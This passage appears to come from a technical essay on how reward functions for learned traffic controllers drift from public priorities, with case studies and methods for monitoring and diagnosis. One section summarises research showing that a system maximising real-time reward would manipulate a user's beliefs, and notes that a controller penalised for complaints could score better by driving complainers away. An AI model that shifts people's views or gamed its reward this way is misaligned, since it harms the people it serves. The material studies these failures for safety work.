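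The meters also saved time for some drivers and delayed others. *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters* (Levinson and Zhang, 2004) found that on Highway 169, one of the freeways, the meters helped drivers travelling more than three exits and hurt those travelling three or fewer.

The consultants surveyed about 500 drivers on four freeway corridors before the shutdown and about 500 during it. Support for modifying the system rose from about 60% to 70%, even though traffic had worsened. Support for returning to the old operation fell from about 20% to 10%, while support for a permanent shutdown stayed at about 20%. Drivers in the second survey appreciated the meters more but were also more likely to think the waits were too long.

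These views are compatible, because during the shutdown drivers saw how the meters had helped the freeway and also got to enter it without waiting. Traffic engineers can measure how much freeway time is saved, and how much safety improves, for each minute of waiting on the ramps. They can't determine from those measurements whether the tradeoff is fair or who should have to wait.

### What the new limits cost

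MnDOT first brought back fewer meters, ran them for shorter hours and released cars faster. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that support for a complete shutdown then fell from 21% to about 14%, a change it attributes to shorter waits. Traffic and safety remained worse than under the old system.

In 2002 MnDOT introduced new rules, still with no learning, that limit waits to four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between freeways. It had added a hard limit instead of a weight. The program sets a minimum release rate for each ramp:

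$$R_{\min} = \frac{N}{T_{\max}}$$

where $N$ is the number of vehicles in the queue and $T_{\max}$ the longest permitted wait. A queue of 40 vehicles on a local ramp, for example, requires the meter to release at least 10 a minute. The program still tries to keep traffic within the capacity of the freeway, but when the two requirements conflict, the wait limit prevails.

The wait limit and the capacity limit often conflicted. Liu and colleagues found that soon after metering began each day, the wait limit overrode the capacity limit and the freeway became congested. Freeway delays and stops were higher than under the old rules. The new system still did better than no meters, but often only marginally, especially in heavy traffic.

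Faults in the programming, rather than the new priority, caused some of this loss. The program often misjudged the length of a queue, and its minimum rates were higher than the four-minute limit required. When Liu and colleagues corrected these faults in a simulation and kept the same limit, congestion started later and was less severe. An agency that had looked only at the first results would have overestimated how much shorter waits worsen congestion.

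### Had the priority changed?

On one reading, the fault in the Minnesota case was there from the start. ZONE had no limit on ramp queues when MnDOT adopted it in 1972, though drivers presumably disliked waiting then too. The engineers' indifference to ramp delay suggests that the omission was not an oversight.

However, the reward function may not have been misspecified from the start. When ramp queues were short, ZONE may have produced acceptable results without a limit, as the invented junction's formula did without counting pedestrians. Traffic then grew, which Cambridge Systematics attributed to the rapid economic growth of the 1990s and a lack of major road building. If drivers in 1972 would have objected just as strongly to a 20-minute wait, the main change was in traffic, and the case belongs with the omissions that grow.

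One clear change was in whose ranking of priorities counted. For nearly three decades, the ranking held by MnDOT's engineers had decided how the ramp meters ran. In 2000 the legislature overruled the engineers, many of whom had no part in the study. MnDOT then adopted an aim that its control program had never included.

The most likely explanation is therefore that growing traffic caused specification drift, and that people acted on it only because of a change of authority. This remains uncertain because the surveys began in September 2000. They recorded a shift in opinion of about ten percentage points over a few weeks, but without comparable figures from the 1970s, nobody can show that drivers then found the original formula acceptable.

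The formula also had a problem that traffic growth does not explain. *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters* reports that the most efficient method of ramp control was also the least equitable. In *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, Zhang and Levinson propose minimising weighted travel time instead of total travel time, which under certain assumptions amounts to counting long ramp waits more than proportionally. A plain total treats one driver waiting 20 minutes the same as ten drivers waiting two minutes each. If each wait were squared, to take an invented example, the one driver would count for 400 and the ten drivers together for 40.

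### California replaces delay with distance

California's legislature changed an official measure of transport impact before any public revolt over a controller. The California Environmental Quality Act requires public agencies to assess how building and road projects affect the environment, including their effect on transport. Agencies used to measure the transport effect mainly by how much a project would delay cars, using a scale called level of service. The scale runs from A for free-flowing traffic to F for what the County of San Diego's *What is Senate Bill 743?* calls "forced flow".

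Senate Bill 743, a 2013 law, was written to replace that measure. The new measure is vehicle miles travelled, the amount of extra driving that a project causes. *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation, quotes the legislature's aims, which include lower greenhouse-gas emissions, less air pollution from traffic and a transport system that serves more than cars.

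The two measures can rank projects in opposite orders. A block of flats in a busy district adds delay at junctions that are already full, but its residents may drive short distances or not at all. The same number of homes beside an empty rural road adds little delay but many miles of driving. Under the old measure, delay, the city developer often had to pay for wider roads or extra turning lanes, which made room for more driving.

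The office describes delay as "never an ideal metric" for environmental effects, which amounts to saying that the measure was misspecified from the start. The office also promotes the new measure, so it has a reason to describe the old one unfavourably. The legislature's reasons point at least partly to a new aim, since a measure of delay could suit a state that wanted free-flowing roads but not one that wanted less driving.

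The change took seven years. The state certified the new guidelines in late 2018 and required every agency to follow them from 1 July 2020. Agencies could switch earlier, and cities with nearly a fifth of the state's population did. Documents that an agency had already released for public review did not need a new analysis. The state has since kept the measure while adjusting the rules around it. For example, Coblentz Law's *CEQA Transportation Mitigation Fees and Other Key Reforms* describes a later law that lets developers pay to offset the extra driving.

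SB 743 is evidence that the state now ranks car delay lower than it did, which gives a city with a learned signal controller a reason to ask whether delay still deserves the same weight against buses, bicycles and people on foot. The law governs the environmental review of projects and does not set signal timing, and it allows cities to keep level-of-service standards in their own plans. Distance driven would be a poor reward for a single junction, because the detectors there cannot measure how far a driver has come and the signal has little influence over it.

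### A federal measure that came and went

The United States government has a set of national measures by which states report how well their main highways perform. Whether carbon dioxide should be among them has depended largely on who was in office. The Federal Highway Administration's *National Performance Management Measures; Assessing Performance of the National Highway System* (2025) gives the history:

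| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | The agency adopts a greenhouse-gas measure |
| May 2018 | It repeals the measure, with effect from July |
| December 2023 | It adopts a new version that requires states to set declining targets |
| 2024 | Federal courts in Texas and Kentucky rule against the new version, after 22 states sue |
| April 2025 | The agency repeals it |

The 2023 version never took effect. The final repeal took effect on 19 May 2025, as Transport Topics reported, and ended the national requirement, though states may still measure these emissions. The agency was interpreting the same law each time, but found authority for the measure in 2017 and 2023 and rejected that reading in 2018 and 2025.

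A state that had run a learned controller during these years and treated each decision as an instruction would have added a carbon term in 2017, removed it in 2018, restored it in 2023 and removed it again in 2024. It would have retrained and retested the controller each time. The law would not have required any of these changes, because the measure required targets and reports and did not regulate signals.

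Quickly revising a reward function to match a new policy is likely to be wasteful if the government may soon reverse the policy. Suppose, in an invented example, that the revision costs as much as the better formula gains in two years. If the chance of reversal is 50% each year, the policy lasts two years on average, so the agency only breaks even before paying to change the formula back. If the chance is 10%, the policy lasts ten years on average and the revision is well worth making.

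Delaying a revision also does harm. A state that expects every new aim to disappear will never revise anything, and Minnesota's drivers put up with long waits for years before the legislature acted. An agency can reduce this harm by measuring the disputed quantity without rewarding it. If the state had recorded carbon dioxide as an oversight metric from 2017, it could have told each new government how the signals affected emissions, and it would have had the data for a new reward term if the policy had lasted.

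### Whose priorities count

A formula could serve the priorities people hold today, those they held at launch, or those they would reach after careful reflection.

Launch priorities have the advantage of being set by a public decision, which people may have relied on when choosing homes and jobs. Today's priorities are those of the people who now wait in the queues. Reflection could correct plain mistakes. For example, Cambridge Systematics found that Minnesota's drivers typically thought they waited about twice as long as they did. But nobody can observe what people would think on reflection, and an official who claims to know can justify almost anything.

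Micah Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of situations and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions open to the system. $\Theta$ is the set of a person's possible states of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_\theta$ is the reward function by which a person in state $\theta$ judges events. $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that action $a$, taken in situation $s$ when the person is in state $\theta$, leads to situation $s'$ and state of mind $\theta'$. An action can therefore change both the world and the reward function by which the person judges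 it.

Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to hold. Their main example is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories. At first, he rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. Showing him three therefore gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with zero for doing nothing. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, even though he did not want this at first.

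| Objective | Whose judgement it uses | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a believer if he began as one |
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Converts him, given three steps or more |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even in one step |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the designer's choice |
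| Unambiguous improvement | Every state of mind he could reach | Does nothing |

The initial reward can lock people into their original views, even though it looks like the safe choice. If Bob began as a believer and later changed his mind, a system with this objective would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. They also prove a result for simple cases with two states of mind. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will change a person's mind if doing so leads to a higher long-run average reward than any policy that leaves it alone.

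A signal controller whose reward depends only on delay and stops cannot improve its score by changing anyone's opinion. That would change if an agency added a penalty for complaints to reflect current public priorities. Long ramp waits might then eventually improve the score, because drivers who give up on the ramp or change jobs stop complaining about it.

A controller that plans a few hours ahead could not learn this, since people take months to change their habits. But the agency could make that mistake if its staff adjusted the formula every year and kept the changes that reduced complaints.

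The unambiguous-improvement objective fails for ramp metering for another reason. Under this objective, a policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function. The model concerns one person at different times, but the same test can be applied to many people at once. Drivers making short trips on Highway 169 were better off with the meters switched off. If switching them off counts as inaction, the test would have ruled out the old metering despite its benefits of $40 million a year. That premise is debatable, however, because switching off 430 meters changed the traffic so much.

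Today's priorities seem to be the best basis for a road agency's reward function, provided that people have experienced the alternatives. Minnesota's shutdown of its ramp meters gave drivers that experience, and opinion moved away from the old system towards a compromise. A few weeks without meters is a crude substitute for reflection, and a survey counts a driver who loses 15 minutes the same as one who gains two, but an agency can at least observe the change in opinion. The priorities at launch then matter mainly as a record of what the reward function was meant to achieve.

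### Designing for priorities that will change

In *Design for value change* (2018), Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at TU Delft, argues that designers who try to build values into technology have given little thought to how those values may change once people are using it. He classifies such changes and proposes technical features for dealing with them, grouped under adaptability, flexibility and robustness. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of social media, where truth and the prevention of harm emerged as new values for deciding which messages to allow.

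At a road agency, adaptability could mean that engineers can revise the controller without replacing it. MnDOT's equipment allowed this, since the same meters could run at faster rates within weeks of the survey. Flexibility could mean that staff can switch the controller between several tested settings, such as one that favours buses.

Robustness could mean choosing a plan that stays acceptable if priorities change. Suppose the invented junction can also run a plan D, with 104 vehicle-hours of delay, 4,300 stops and 15 pedestrian-hours of waiting. The full costs to the city are then:

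| Value of a pedestrian-hour | Plan A | Plan B | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (at launch) | 150 | 165.5 | 154.5 |
| 4 (after reweighting) | 220 | 204 | 207 |

Plan D is never the best of the three plans in this table, but it is always within 4.5 of the best, whereas plan A can be 16 worse and plan B 15.5. A controller trained on the launch formula would not choose plan D, because its reward of −147 is lower than plan A's −140. The city would have to ask for robustness explicitly and accept a loss of 4.5 every hour until priorities changed, which they might never do.

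Robustness also helps only with changes that somebody has foreseen. Plan D protects against a rise in the value placed on pedestrian time, but it may be no better than plan A if night-time noise becomes a priority. Adaptability is more useful for aims that nobody foresaw, but a formula that is easy to change is also easy to change too often, as a state would have been tempted to do under the federal carbon measure. Van de Poel's features make revision possible but do not determine whose priorities should guide it, and the analysis by Carroll and colleagues suggests that no formula will determine that either.

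## Recording the assumptions and watching for warning signs

Engineers need to know a reward function's original assumptions to tell whether it has drifted. Ten years after launch, the people who set the invented junction's penalty of 36 seconds per stop may have left, and the number alone does not show whether it represented fuel or comfort, or was a software default. A record made at launch keeps that information, and regular checks against it can give early warning of drift. The evidence for such checks comes mostly from safety engineering and industrial quality control, with one lesson from a real learned system on Interstate 24.

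### What to write down at launch

Gilbert and colleagues designed the reward report as a document that designers keep updating for as long as the system runs. They contrast it with the model card, an existing summary format for trained models, which leaves out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. The last of these matters most for drift, because designers who name the evidence at launch don't yet have a failure to explain away. The sample reports, including one for a traffic-control project called Project Flow, show that people can fill in the format, but not that it helps anyone notice a reward function going wrong.

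For a traffic signal, the record can have one row for each term, each hard limit and each known omission. This one is for the invented junction, and its entries are invented too:

| Part of the specification | What it stands for | Design assumption | Data and date | Agreed by | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle delay, weight 1 | People's lost time | Vehicles on every approach carry about 1.5 people | Roadside count, May 2026 | Transport committee | One approach averages more than 2 people per vehicle, or fewer than 1 |
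| Stops, 24 of the 36 seconds | Fuel | Nearly all vehicles burn fuel | Registration records, April 2026 | Signals engineer | Electric cars reach two-thirds of traffic |
| Stops, the other 12 seconds | Discomfort and crash risk | A stop is as risky as it was at launch | Crash records, 2021–2025 | Road safety team | Rear-end crashes per million stops halve or double |
| Pedestrian waiting, weight 0 | A known omission | Waiting is too small, and worth too little, to change the best plan | Video count, May 2026: 20 pedestrian-hours per hour, valued at 0.5 each | City council | Pedestrian numbers reach 4.4 times the launch count, or the council values a pedestrian-hour above 2.2 |
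| Minimum green, 12 seconds | Time to finish crossing | Almost everyone walks at 1.2 metres per second or faster | Video timing, May 2026 | Road safety team | More than 2 people in 100 are still crossing when the green ends |

The pedestrian row is the easiest to lose. An engineer can copy the weights out of the program years later, but the program doesn't record why something was left out.

The limits of 4.4 and 2.2 come from comparing plans A and B with everything else as it was at launch. If 60% of cars were electric, the lower stop penalty would reduce the pedestrian limit from 4.4 to about 3.8. If the junction could also run the compromise plan D, plan A would stop being the best choice at 2.8 times the launch count. Adding more plans can lower that point but never raise it. A real controller has many possible timings, so its engineers would have to look for such points by changing the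 traffic in a simulator, retraining, and scoring the results by the city's full costs.

The record should also include the results the agency considered acceptable at launch, the weights it rejected, and the launch data, which the agency should check first. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) reports that the project team on Interstate 24 in Tennessee concluded that quality control has to come before baseline data collection. If a faulty detector misses a fifth of the vehicles in the launch year, its repair will later look like an increase in traffic. The team also found that even simple dashboards were valuable and worth setting up early.

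### Turning an assumption into a measurement

A record of assumptions is useful only if someone keeps checking it against actual conditions. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes a way to organise these checks for safety-critical systems such as chemical plants, and suggests that it also works for properties other than safety. Leveson's leading indicators are warning signs that an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. They are meant to find assumptions that were wrong from the start as well as those that became wrong later, so an indicator alone cannot show whether the specification was originally wrong or has drifted.

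Each indicator needs a record of the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it has failed. For the fuel part of the stop penalty, a city might check the share of electric cars in passing traffic every January. If that share has grown too large, the city might recalculate the penalty and test the new value in simulation.

Leveson wants the response decided in advance because people tend to play down unwelcome signals, and she suggests that someone outside the project may need to do the checking. Before the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, the chemical plant had turned off a refrigeration unit and raised the threshold of its high-temperature alarm to match, which removed the early warning. A road agency would repeat that mistake if it raised its limit on pedestrian waiting times whenever they came close to the limit.

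An assumption also needs a named person to check it. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The designers of their collision-avoidance system had assumed that airlines trained pilots to obey it when it contradicted a ground controller. One of the airlines involved had not trained its pilots this way for a long time, and apparently nobody had been checking.

Leveson calls changes with a known date "signposts". Planners can prepare a response to them in advance, as a city could for the opening of a new station. For unplanned changes, somebody has to periodically check whether each assumption still holds.

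Collecting more data doesn't remove the need to choose what to check. The Space Shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month before the loss of Columbia, and none of them helped predict it. Leveson chooses assumptions by asking whether they could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is, and ranks them by the harm that could follow. Almost any assumption about traffic could fail over ten years, so for a reward function the choice depends mostly on the ranking. An agency could start with the assumptions where the smallest change would make a different plan best.

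The evidence that this approach works is modest. A related method, tried at a drinking-water plant, produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. The plant adopted 14 of the 43. This suggests that informal lists probably miss many warning signs, but the trial did not count how many problems the signs caught.

*Requirements Monitoring in Dynamic Environments* (Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather, 1995) proposes a similar idea for software engineering. Code inserted into a running system gathers evidence of whether, and how far, the system meets its requirements. The results can alert the system's maintainers that its environment no longer matches what its designers assumed.

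*Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems* (Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, 2011) shows how to word an assumption so that code can check it. The paper takes the assumption "suppliers are always open", which will sometimes be false, and turns it into a requirement that the assumption fail no more than 2% of the time in any month. The new version specifies what to count, a threshold and a period. At the junction, "the detectors register bicycles" could become "the detectors register at least 95% of the bicycles visible on video in each monthly sample".

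Souza and colleagues also write requirements about trends, for example that a monthly success rate must not fall twice in a row, and requirements about other requirements. In their ambulance-dispatch example, a database search must succeed 95% of the time each week, and that weekly target must be met in 75% of cases over a month. One bad week leads to a small correction, and several lead to a deeper investigation.

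This works for assumptions that can be checked against sensor data or records. A person has to check assumptions about priorities by reading plans, laws and surveys on a schedule, because no detector can register that a council now values a pedestrian-hour at 4.

Indicators can also fail. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second layer of indicators for automated driving, to monitor whether the first performs as expected. If the junction's camera stopped counting pedestrians after dark, recorded waiting would fall, and only an occasional hand count would reveal why.

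### Why the reward curve is a poor alarm

The reward is the easiest number to watch, because the controller's software already calculates it. But it can stay excellent even when its formula no longer matches what the city wants, because training and retraining both select a policy that keeps it high. This happened at the invented junction when pedestrian numbers grew fivefold.

The reward also changes for reasons unrelated to drift. If traffic grows by 10%, delay and stops increase, so the reward falls even if the formula still ranks every plan correctly. A fall is a good reason to check the traffic, the detectors and the age of the policy, but a steady reward is no evidence that the formula is still right.

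Robots that carry out planned missions have a similar problem. In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues describe silent mission failures, in which a mission goes wrong without the user realising it. They propose monitoring the assumptions behind the plan while the robot carries it out.

### Other warning signs

The most direct sign of drift is a steady reward while oversight metrics worsen, because it shows that results are getting worse in a way the reward formula does not measure. The formula may still select the best plan, however, since that plan may not have changed.

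More frequent corrections by safety guards or operators show growing disagreement with the controller. On Interstate 24, for example, the system sends recommendations to a traffic management centre, whose staff can count how often they reject one. Corrections should be measured as a share of all decisions, since a busier controller will receive more of them. Even a rise in that share has several possible causes, including a stale policy, a broken sensor and a new shift of operators. Sometimes the guard itself is at fault, as Minnesota's wait limit partly was. A low rate can also mislead if operators have stopped paying attention.

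Complaints can reveal harm that nobody measures, especially when they come from one place or group. Twenty complaints about a single crossing near a school may point to a problem that a citywide average would hide. But complaints are a poor guide to the size of a problem, because people may overestimate their waits, as Minnesota's drivers did, and those who do not know whom to contact may never complain. A cluster of complaints is therefore a good reason to measure the problem directly.

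A change in the mix of vehicles can give earlier warning, because it may come years before the formula selects a wrong plan. Software can detect some changes automatically. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) describes a method that looks for shifts in the combined pattern of observations, actions and rewards, and tests it on a simulated junction where the volume of traffic changes. The method can only detect changes in what the controller records, so it would not notice that some cars now travel empty. It is also designed for conditions that last a few hours, such as a rush hour. To find drift, an agency has to compare this year's rush hour with the same period in the launch year.

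Detecting a new law or transport plan requires no statistics, and such changes are often announced in advance, as California's Senate Bill 743 was. A law can show that official priorities have changed, but it rarely specifies a coefficient, and the next government may reverse it, as happened with the federal carbon measure.

Engineers can also compare results on the road with the simulator's predictions for the same traffic. The two will differ somewhat from the first day, so the launch record should include the size of the gap. Suppose the simulator predicted 27 seconds of delay at launch and the measured delay was 31. If that gap of 4 seconds later grows to 10, drivers, vehicles or detectors probably no longer behave as the model assumes. A small, stable gap does not rule out a problem, because a simulator that leaves out pedestrians can match vehicle delay perfectly while the reward function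 neglects them.

### A statistical alarm, worked through

Weekly figures rise and fall by chance, so an agency needs a rule for deciding which increases to investigate. An ordinary control chart raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean. A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up smaller deviations until they amount to strong evidence. For detecting an increase, the formula is

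$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} - k\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's reading, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation from the launch period. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds the threshold $h = 5$. The allowance $k$ pulls the sum back towards zero in normal weeks, and the floor at zero stops a run of good weeks from delaying a later alarm. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect, so $k = 0.5$ suits a shift of one standard deviation.

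Suppose pedestrian waiting at the invented junction averaged 20 pedestrian-hours at launch, with a standard deviation of 2. Ten later weeks look like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 21 | 19 | 22 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 22 | 23 | 22 | 24 |
| Standard deviations from launch mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
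| Sum $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

The sum passes 5 in week 10. No reading is more than two standard deviations above the mean, so an ordinary chart would have stayed silent. The sum was last at zero in week 2, which makes week 3 the best estimate of when the change began. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a formula for the new mean, in which $N$ is the number of weeks since the sum left zero:

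$$\mu + \sigma k + \frac{\sigma S_t}{N} = 20 + 1 + \frac{2 \times 6.5}{8} \approx 22.6$$

Waiting has almost certainly risen, but plan B does not overtake plan A until waiting under plan A reaches about 89 pedestrian-hours. The alarm is a reason to look for a cause, but the launch record shows that the reward function does not need changing yet.

A chart that covers only increases, like the one above, raises false alarms about half as often as one that also covers decreases. *XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999) gives an average of 931 readings between false alarms for the first kind and 465 for the second. With weekly readings, that is nearly 18 years and about nine years. Both kinds take 10.4 weeks on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation in a direction they cover.

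An approximation that Bourazas attributes to Siegmund gives almost the same figures for the one-sided chart. For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations,

$$\text{average weeks to an alarm} \approx \frac{e^{a} - a - 1}{2(k-\delta)^2}, \qquad a = 2(k-\delta)(h + 1.166)$$

With no shift, $a$ is 6.166 and the result is 938 weeks. With a shift of one standard deviation, $a$ is −6.166 and the result is 10.3 weeks.

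*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two kinds of chart, both covering increases and decreases. The figures are average numbers of readings before an alarm:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Cumulative-sum chart | Ordinary chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The ordinary chart detects large, sudden changes slightly faster, so many users run both charts. Watching for both increases and decreases also helps at a junction, because pedestrian waiting can fall when people give up on the crossing.

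False alarms would come an average of 465 weeks apart, or about nine years, but the chance of one in any given year is roughly one in ten. An agency that kept one-sided charts for 20 unrelated metrics would get a false alarm about every 47 weeks. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would lengthen that interval to about 128 weeks, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation would take 12.4 weeks instead of 10.4.

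### Seasons, slow trends and missing data

All these averages assume that readings are independent and vary around a constant mean, which is rarely true of traffic data. If pedestrians wait one standard deviation longer than usual every winter, the chart will tend to raise a false alarm about ten weeks into each winter. Comparing each week with the same week of the launch year removes the seasonal effect. But the difference between two independent weeks varies more than either week alone, so a standard deviation of 2 becomes 2.8. Several years of data would make a better baseline, but a new controller has none.

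Neighbouring weeks also tend to be alike, because roadworks or bad weather can last a month. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to average 200 readings between false alarms averages only 38 when half of each deviation carries over to the next reading. The usual remedy is to forecast each reading from earlier ones and chart the forecast errors. This slows detection, because the forecasts partly adapt to a lasting change. In the same example, a shift of one standard deviation in the readings becomes a lasting shift of only about 0.58 standard deviations in the errors. With the junction's threshold of 5, the chart would then need about 28 weeks to detect the shift instead of 10.

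Slow trends are even harder to detect. Suppose waiting rises by 0.01 standard deviations a week, or about half a standard deviation a year. Without random variation, the sum would stay at zero for the first 50 weeks, until the rise exceeded the allowance, and would pass 5 in week 82. Random variation usually makes the alarm come earlier. Software by Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, calculates the average time to an alarm for trends like this.

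An agency can also miss a slow trend by updating the baseline. If waiting rises by a quarter of a standard deviation a year and staff reset the mean every January to the previous year's average, the readings will be only about a quarter of a standard deviation above the new baseline. The chart takes about 140 weeks to detect a shift that small, but staff reset the baseline again after 52. At least one chart should therefore keep the launch baseline for as long as the controller runs.

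A chart can only track a quantity that someone measures. A push button at a crossing registers that somebody wants to cross, but not how many people are waiting. Staff could count them by hand one day each quarter, but the chart needs about ten readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, which would take two and a half years. That may be soon enough for the gradual spread of electric cars, but for a new station, the opening date gives a much faster warning than the chart. Night-time noise has no row in the invented city's table and no baseline, so the first sign of a problem will probably be a complaint, and by then it will be too late to measure how noisy the junction was at launch.

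## Telling drift from an original misspecification

An alarm or repeated complaints show that something is wrong at a junction, but not how long it has been wrong. Pedestrians may be waiting too long because the policy is out of date, because the formula has drifted, or because the formula never suited the city. To find out which, engineers can retrain the controller on the old formula. If that doesn't help, they can judge the results under old and new conditions and under old and new priorities.

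### Retrain on the old formula first

The engineers train a new policy on the unchanged reward, in a simulator that reproduces current traffic. They keep the network size, training length, observations and permitted actions as they were at launch, so that only the traffic differs. Then they compare the old and new policies by the city's current full costs, because scores computed from the reward can't show whether the reward itself is faulty. If the new policy's results are acceptable, the old policy was stale and the reward formula can stay unchanged.

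One training run is not enough, since results vary between runs (Cabrejas Egea and colleagues trained each of their controllers ten times). A new policy may also find a way to score well that the old one never found. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) tests for this in rewards learned from data by freezing the reward and training a new policy on it. If retraining makes the city's results worse, the reward is inadequate now, but that does not show whether it was adequate at launch.

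### Four combinations of old and new

Suppose ten years have passed at the first invented junction. A thousand stops now harm the city as much as 4 vehicle-hours of delay, instead of 10. (An all-electric fleet would only bring this down to 5 under the earlier invented numbers, so suppose automatic braking has also made stops less dangerous.) Pedestrian waiting has grown to 30 hours under plan A and 16 under plan B, and the city now counts a pedestrian-hour at 2 instead of 0.5. Vehicle delay and the number of stops are the same as at launch.

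The written reward still gives plan A −140 and plan B −160, so retraining produces plan A again. The full costs to the city are:

| Conditions | Priorities | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 150 | 165.5 | A |
| New | Old | 131 | 138 | A |
| Old | New | 180 | 182 | A |
| New | New | 176 | 162 | B |

In the last row, for example, plan A's penalties are 100 for delay, 16 for stops and 60 for pedestrian waiting. Plan A was right at launch and is wrong now, so the formula has drifted. Neither the new traffic nor the new priorities would have caused the drift alone, so an agency that studied only one of them would have found the formula sound.

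Suppose instead that the city had already valued a pedestrian-hour at 3 when the controller was launched. Plan A would then have cost 200 and plan B 193, which makes this an original misspecification. The formula, the traffic and the controller's behaviour at launch would have been the same in both cases, so the diagnosis depends only on what the city wanted at the time.

When a formula passes in the first row and fails in the last, the two middle rows show the cause. If it fails with new conditions alone, changes in traffic or vehicles were enough to spoil it, and if it fails with new priorities alone, the change in priorities was enough. A formula that was wrong at launch, and so fails in the first row, can also pass in the last by luck if the pedestrians it neglected have since moved to another route.

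A real controller chooses among far more than two plans, so its engineers would have to train one policy on the written reward for each set of conditions and one on the city's full costs for each of the four combinations. That is six training jobs before any repeats. In each combination, the loss caused by the written reward is the difference in full cost between the two policies.

This four-way comparison is a new construction based on the earlier definitions of drift and misspecification, not an established method. The closest published method is for programs that make predictions rather than control equipment. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) calculate how accurate such a program would be if only some of the causes had changed. They then divide the total loss of accuracy among the causes using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each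 cause's effect over every order in which the changes could have happened.

At the junction, the quantity to divide is plan A's advantage, which goes from 15.5 at launch to −14 now, a change of 29.5:

| | Effect if it comes first | Effect if it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conditions | 8.5 | 16 | 12.25 |
| New priorities | 13.5 | 21 | 17.25 |

The order matters because the changes multiply. Plan B now saves 14 pedestrian-hours instead of 9, and each of the five extra hours is worth 1.5 more than before, so the two orders differ by 7.5. The averages fairly describe how much each change contributed, but they don't show that neither change alone would have reversed the ranking.

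Zhang and colleagues also show that two different causes can produce exactly the same loss of accuracy, so nobody can find the cause from the data without knowing how the system works. Similarly, at the junction, the right penalty for a thousand stops might have fallen to 4 because cars waste less energy (a change in conditions) or because the council cares less about energy (a change in priorities), and the arithmetic is the same in both cases. A launch record of what the stop penalty stood for would distinguish the two.

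### Where the figures come from

Plan B has never run on the road, so its figures have to come from a simulator. Engineers can load the simulator with detector logs from the launch year and check that it reproduces the delays plan A caused then. Only if it does can they rely on its figures for plan B. They then repeat the process with current traffic.

An agency can answer some questions from its logs alone. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) discusses a program trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, and separates the effect of meeting different cases from the effect of the same cases turning out differently. An agency can do something similar by comparing hours with 1,200 vehicles in the launch year and now. If the same policy now causes more delay at the same volume, something has changed that the vehicle counts don't show, such as how quickly cars pull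 away.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a partial change by giving some old records more weight than others. This requires the old records to include some examples of the new conditions. If the busiest hour in the launch year had 200 pedestrians and a normal hour now has 600, reweighting the old records won't help, and the engineers have to simulate the new conditions.

Old priorities are harder to recover, but past decisions can set limits on them. Suppose that in the launch year the council rejected a change at another crossing that would have saved 5 pedestrian-hours but added 4 vehicle-hours. This suggests that it valued a pedestrian-hour at less than 0.8 vehicle-hours. If it approved a change that saved 10 pedestrian-hours but added 3 vehicle-hours, the value was above 0.3. Plan A was the better plan at launch for any value below about 2.2, so the exact number doesn't matter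 here.

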